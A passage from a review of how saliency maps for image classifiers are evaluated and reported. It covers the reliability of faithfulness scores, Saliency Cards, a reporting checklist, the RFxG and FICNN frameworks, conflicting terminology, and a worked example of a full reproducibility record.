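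Disagreement between two scores is harder to defend when both are meant to measure the same quality, but it can still be justified. A network in which pixels matter only in groups will respond differently to removing one pixel than to removing a hundred. The treatment of negative values also explains the reversal between removal orders. But a change of ranking after a negligible disturbance has no comparable justification.

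Correlations between scores, which many of these studies rely on, can't separate the two explanations alone. Random error in either score lowers the correlation, and psychologists have a standard formula for how much:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the correlations of each score with a repeat of itself. The formula is for ordinary correlations and holds only roughly for rank correlations. For the absolute gradient, Tomsett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between the faithfulness score and AOPC. If each score had a repeat correlation of 0.4, the true correlation would be 0.85, so the scores would measure nearly the same thing but with a lot of noise. If each had a repeat correlation of 0.9, the true correlation would be 0.38, so the low agreement would be mostly because the scores measure different things.

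Tomsett and colleagues left out this repeat correlation, known as test-retest reliability, because the classifier and the explanation methods give the same output every time. But a score that fills pixels with random colours or samples them at random varies between runs. Computing it twice on the same maps with different random numbers would measure its test-retest reliability. For a score with a fixed fill, comparing results from two separate samples of pixels could give a similar figure.

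## Proposals for common terms and reporting

Two papers can rank the same explanation methods differently just because one team blurred the removed pixels and the other blackened them. Readers can check for this only if both papers state their settings, so several groups have proposed standard terms or checklists. How useful these are depends on how much the settings change the results.

### How much the settings matter

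Bansal and colleagues varied one setting at a time and scored the resulting maps by deletion, by insertion and by how well they located the object. They tested GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a "robust" version of each, trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly.

The location scores varied most. When the researchers changed a setting, the standard deviation of a single photograph's score averaged 51% of the mean score for the ordinary networks and 31% for the robust ones. LIME maps changed even when only the random seed differed.

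Papers usually report an average over many photographs, which hides much of this variation. Suppose a new seed moves each photograph's score up or down independently, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average over 1,735 photographs then has a standard deviation of 0.0024, because the changes mostly cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a setting that shifts every score in the same direction.

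This probably explains part of the largest differences that Bansal and colleagues found between settings. LIME divides a photograph into patches called superpixels, and changing their number made the average insertion score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small area that, when blurred, sharply lowers the class score. For this method, changing the number of search steps had 74 times the effect of changing the seed, and changing the blur radius had 16.6 times the effect. These ratios compare averages, so the seed may still affect a single map. The paper's introduction gives the largest ratio as 10, which doesn't match its results section.

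The weights matter too, and the name of an architecture doesn't identify them. A paper could use "ResNet-50" for either the ordinary network, which classified 75.59% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, or the robust one, which classified 56.25% correctly. The robust network's gradient maps showed visible outlines of objects, while the ordinary network's looked like noise. Guided backpropagation obscured this difference by raising the average structural similarity of the ordinary network's maps to the robust network's gradient maps from 0.239 to 0.377. This could mislead users, as Bansal and colleagues warn, but some of the similarity may be real because both networks classified these photographs correctly.

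One paper starts its insertion test from an image of zeros, while Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred photograph, so the two papers' insertion scores aren't comparable.

### Saliency Cards

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, propose a standard summary page for each explanation method. They reviewed 25 papers that introduced methods and 33 evaluations, and arrived at ten attributes:

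| Group | Attribute | What the author of a card describes |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Determinism | Whether the same image, class and network always give the same map |
| Methodology | Hyperparameter dependence | Which settings the user has to choose and how much they matter |
| Methodology | Model agnosticism | How much access to the network the method needs |
| Methodology | Computational efficiency | How long a map takes to compute |
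| Methodology | Semantic directness | How simple it is to explain what the values mean |
| Sensitivity | Input sensitivity | Whether the map reflects the network's response to changes in the image |
| Sensitivity | Label sensitivity | Whether the map changes with the class explained |
| Sensitivity | Model sensitivity | Whether the map changes when the network changes in a meaningful way |
| Perceptibility | Minimality | How many unnecessary features get high values |
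| Perceptibility | Perceptual correspondence | Whether what people see in the map matches its values |

Boggust and colleagues tried the cards in 30- to 60-minute interviews with nine people. Eight had used explanation methods and had chosen them largely because they were popular. The ninth, a radiologist, had never used one.

The participants' priorities conflicted. A computational biologist wanted maps with few highlighted features, because colleagues had to check long amino acid sequences by hand. A developer of explanation methods wanted maps with many, so as not to miss a feature that the network shouldn't be using. The radiologist wanted the same map every time but didn't mind noise, which is familiar from medical images. These differences support the decision not to rank methods on a single scale. The study doesn't show that cards lead to better choices, because it had no comparison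 group and didn't test how well the chosen methods worked.

A card documents a method in general, not a particular use of it. The Grad-CAM card can note that users have to choose a layer, but readers of a paper still need to know which layer it used. The test results on a card are also hard to summarize. Boggust and colleagues sort published results into pass, fail and inconclusive, and acknowledge that this is sometimes subjective. For Integrated Gradients, the result of the parameter randomization test can depend on whether the map keeps its signs, so a card would need to include that detail with the result.

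### Sarpong and Commey's checklist

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, focus on individual studies. They argue that every attribution depends on choices that authors often leave unstated, and sort these choices into five kinds:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference with which the image is compared
- the path from the reference to the image
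- the perturbation distribution, which defines the altered images that a method tries
- the conservation rule, which determines what quantity a method passes down through the network

Their checklist asks authors to report ten items:

1. the model, its training and the output explained, such as a logit or a probability
2. what counts as a feature, and whether the values are signed, clipped, smoothed or otherwise changed for display
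3. the baseline or reference distribution
4. the value function or perturbation distribution
5. the path or sampling scheme, with the number of steps or samples
6. the axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't
7. the approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty
8. the result of at least one randomization test
9. at least one score for faithfulness and one for stability
10. the known failure modes that could apply

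This list is much closer to what a reader needs to repeat a study. Reporting the second item alone would resolve many of the ambiguities about absolute values and normalization. But the list was designed mainly around methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The table of the five choices has no example from the Grad-CAM family, and no item covers the layer, code or software versions.

The checklist also requires less detail about the test than about the map. In their example for an image classifier, Sarpong and Commey specify a blurred baseline with a standard deviation of 30 pixels and a path of 200 steps. They report an insertion score of 0.74 without giving the starting canvas or the step size, although they note elsewhere that the score depends on the canvas. They also report a pass in the randomization test without giving the similarity measure or the threshold. For the second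 item, they state only that the features are pixels, so readers can't tell even from this example whether the map's values are signed.

### The question a map answers

Elisha and colleagues want authors to say which question their map answers. Their scheme, RFxG, classifies these questions by "reference frame" and "granularity". The reference frame is either one class ("Why husky?") or a comparison ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The granularity is either a single class or a group ("Why dog?"). Fur texture might help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but help little with telling a dog from a cat. For comparisons, they make a contrastive map by applying the usual method to the difference between two class scores.

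Authors also have to state the target score, because it can change which of these questions a map answers. A class's probability depends on every class's logit, so a map of that probability already involves a comparison with all the other classes. If "husky" and "shih-tzu" are the only classes, the gradient of the husky probability is a positive multiple of the gradient of the difference between the two logits. A Grad-CAM map that one author labels "Why husky?" can then be identical, after rescaling, to one that another author labels "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Elisha and colleagues use the same symbol for probabilities in the main text and for logits in the appendix on contrastive Grad-CAM, which adds to the ambiguity.

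They also introduce four versions of the deletion test, one of which has a flaw that a random control might have revealed. The contrastivity score CCS uses a map of the evidence for class $B$ over the predicted class $A$. It removes the marked regions and averages what remains of the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CCS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[p_A(x_\alpha)-p_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

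$x_\alpha$ is the image without its top-ranked fraction $\alpha$ of pixels. A higher score is supposed to be better, but the formula doesn't subtract the difference in the original image. Suppose one map marks only empty sky, and removing those pixels leaves the probabilities at 0.90 and 0.05, a difference of 0.85. Another map marks real evidence for $B$, and removing those pixels lowers the probabilities to 0.60 and 0, a difference of 0.60. The useless map scores better at that step.

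The full test removes up to 90% of the image, so it eventually removes part of the object even when it follows the useless map. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 22.64 out of 100 and Integrated Gradients scored 13.48. The results tables give no score for a random removal order, so it isn't clear whether either method beats chance. The other three scores do compare the altered image with the original.

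### Explaining a decision or interpreting a model

In *FICNN*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) object to the common use of "explanation" and "interpretation" as synonyms. They define explanation as justifying a model's prediction for a given input, and interpretation as finding out what the model has learned from its training data. By these definitions, in Zeiler and Fergus's work with a car photograph, finding that a feature map responded to text is interpretation, and finding that the probability dropped when they covered the wheel is explanation.

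Their framework classifies interpretation methods by six factors:

- whether interpretability is built into the model or added after training
- whether the method depends on the class
- whether its output corresponds to concepts that people recognize
- what annotations it needs
- how much of the network it covers
- what form its output takes

None of the six describes how anyone tested a method, although Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas discuss evaluation separately.

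The distinction is useful, but existing names don't follow it. For example, the framework classifies Invertible Concept-based Explanation as an interpretation method. An author who adopted these definitions would have to tell readers why a method with "explanation" in its name doesn't explain decisions.

### Where the definitions conflict

An author couldn't simply adopt the vocabulary of all four papers, because they define several common words differently:

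| Term | One use | Another use |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation, interpretability | Finding out what a model has learned (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas) | How well a person can predict, check or change a model's behaviour from its structure (Sarpong and Commey) |
| Explanation | A justification of one prediction (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas) | A broad category that includes rules and examples (Sarpong and Commey) |
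| Saliency | The plain input gradient (Sarpong and Commey) | Any method that scores input features (Boggust and colleagues) |
| Baseline | A reference image (Sarpong and Commey) | Possibly a rival class (Elisha and colleagues) |
| Faithfulness | A goal too broad to test as one quality (Boggust and colleagues) | The quality that all four new scores measure (Elisha and colleagues) |

Readers could easily confuse the conflicting meanings of "baseline", because an Integrated Gradients map can have both a black reference image and a rival class. The sentence "we used a convertible as the baseline" could refer to either a photograph of a convertible or the class score for "convertible".

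Most of these terms describe what someone computed, whereas Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties name qualities of an explanation. Authors can avoid the conflicts between terms by describing the computation. For example, "the gradient of the logit for 'husky', with signs" means the same thing under all four vocabularies.

Even one team can use different terms for the same scores. Bansal and colleagues call them "accuracy scores" in the abstract of their preprint and "correctness scores" in the abstract in the conference record. One of these scores measures how well the map locates the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

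### Seventy-two measurements from one sentence

Suppose a paper says only "We used Grad-CAM and report deletion", and its authors had these options:

- explaining the logit or the probability
- using one of three layers
- applying the ReLU or leaving it out
- replacing pixels with black, the average colour or a blurred copy
- removing 224 pixels at a time (about 0.4% of the image) or 10% at a time

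That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible measurements, and a reader wouldn't know which one to try to reproduce. Some would give similar results. For example, leaving out the ReLU hardly changes the order of the most positive pixels, so the curve would start in much the same way.

The count can also show how far each proposal would help with this particular sentence:

| What the authors add | Measurements left |
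|---|---|
| A link to the Grad-CAM card | 72 |
| A statement that the map explains a decision, as in FICNN | 72 |
| The question the map answers, as in RFxG | 72 |
| The RFxG test settings as well (black pixels, steps of 10%) | 12 |
| The ten items of Sarpong and Commey's checklist | 18 |

The 18 combinations that remain under the checklist come from the three layers, three replacement values and two step sizes. No item specifically requires these details, though a conscientious author might report them because Sarpong and Commey want other researchers to be able to reproduce the result. Saliency Cards and FICNN each leave 72 combinations, but this isn't a criticism of how well they serve their intended purposes, since neither was designed to document a single measurement.

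A paper needs only one longer sentence to state all five choices: "We report deletion for Grad-CAM maps of the predicted class's logit at the last residual block of ResNet-50, after the ReLU, replacing 224 pixels per step with the average colour."

### The full record

Someone who wants to repeat the measurement exactly needs more than that sentence. A complete record for this invented study could fit in an appendix:

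| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model weights | ResNet-50 from torchvision with the weights `IMAGENET1K_V1`; checksum of the file; network in evaluation mode |
| Images | 1,000 photographs drawn at random from the ImageNet validation set, including any that the network misclassifies; list of file names |
| Preprocessing | Shorter side resized to 256 pixels; central crop of 224 by 224; values scaled to 0–1; channel means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 subtracted; results divided by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 |
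| Method | Grad-CAM for the logit of the class predicted on the original image; output of the last residual block, 7 by 7 cells; ReLU on |
| Post-processing | Bilinear interpolation to 224 by 224 without aligned corners; no rescaling before the test; ties in random order |
| Test | Highest values removed first, 224 pixels per step, until none remain; average colour as replacement; probability of the same class recorded before the first step and after each of the 224 steps; area under straight lines between the points, with the share of pixels removed running from 0 to 1 |
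| Random control | Ten maps per photograph, each made from a 7 by 7 grid of random numbers and enlarged in the same way |
| Seeds | 0 for choosing photographs, 1 for ties, 2 to 11 for the random maps |
| Uncertainty | Mean difference between Grad-CAM and the control on the same photographs, with a 95% interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples of the photographs |
| Code | Repository and commit; Python 3.11.9, PyTorch 2.3.1, torchvision 0.18.1 and Captum 0.7.0; `relu_attributions=True`; graphics card |

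This leaves one measurement, apart from tiny differences in arithmetic between machines. The map explains a logit while the test measures a probability, so the record has to include both. If an author could choose these separately, the original sentence could describe 144 measurements instead of 72. Bansal and colleagues specify in their supplement that they explain a softmax probability, which readers couldn't have inferred from the names of the methods.

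The random control uses enlarged grids so that it removes compact areas, as a Grad-CAM map does. The comparison therefore depends mostly on where those areas are. The bootstrap resamples the 1,000 photographs many times, with replacement, to estimate how much the result depends on which ones were chosen. It doesn't cover variation from retraining the network, so a claim about ResNet-50 in general would require several trained copies and the seed for each.

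Software versions matter because a library's defaults can change the map, as the conflicting documentation for tf-keras-vis suggests. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) published a repository with their paper that lists PyTorch and Python 3.6.7 and includes a requirements file for the other libraries. This is good practice, although the repository covers only some of the main results. Boggust and colleagues name the implementation they used to time each of 11 methods, but give no version numbers in their appendix.

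Elisha and colleagues write that they used every method's default settings, which is informative only if readers know which version of each method they used. Their appendix shows that the method labelled "SHAP" is Captum's GradientSHAP, and that "Rollout" is a version with gradients added. A reader who ran another form of SHAP could get different scores even if neither they nor the original team made a mistake.

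### Uptake, and what a checklist can't fix

The papers offer little evidence that other researchers use these proposals. Boggust and colleagues set up a public repository with a template and example cards. The computational biologist they interviewed looked forward to making a card, which shows interest but not use. They also point out that researchers have widely adopted similar documents for models and datasets, so the idea is at least realistic. Sarpong and Commey describe their checklist as a proposal, not a community-ratified standard. In their comparison with ten earlier surveys, they credit none with a checklist and don't include Saliency Cards.

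A more basic objection is that a checklist can improve the form of a paper without making its conclusions valid. Sarpong and Commey are partly open to this objection because they argue that dependence on a baseline counts as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or claim that their attribution is the canonical one. But Boggust and colleagues give the example of an X-ray in which black pixels indicate a fracture. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives those pixels an attribution of zero. Stating the baseline correctly in the paper would not make the map any less misleading to a radiologist.

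The biologist in the interviews raised a similar doubt about tests of model sensitivity, because randomizing a redundant layer may not change how the network works. A card would list an unchanged map as a failure even if the layer was redundant.

The objection that documentation can't make a bad test good is correct, but readers often need documentation to discover that a test is bad. For example, they can object to a black baseline only if they know it was used, and the name "Integrated Gradients" doesn't tell them. Some items also improve the evidence itself. A random control can reveal that a score is no better than chance, and a comparison on the same photographs can show that a small difference is probably noise. If a journal had room for only a few requirements, these would be better choices than a list of axioms.

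Even a complete record can mislead if it describes only the result chosen for publication. Suppose researchers tried all 72 measurements and reported the best one. If the results were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would on average be about 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. In practice many of the settings would give similar results, so the advantage would be smaller, but it wouldn't disappear. Arras and colleagues, for example, reported openly that they had picked the best way of combining colour channels for each method. The record above should also list the other settings tried and their scores.
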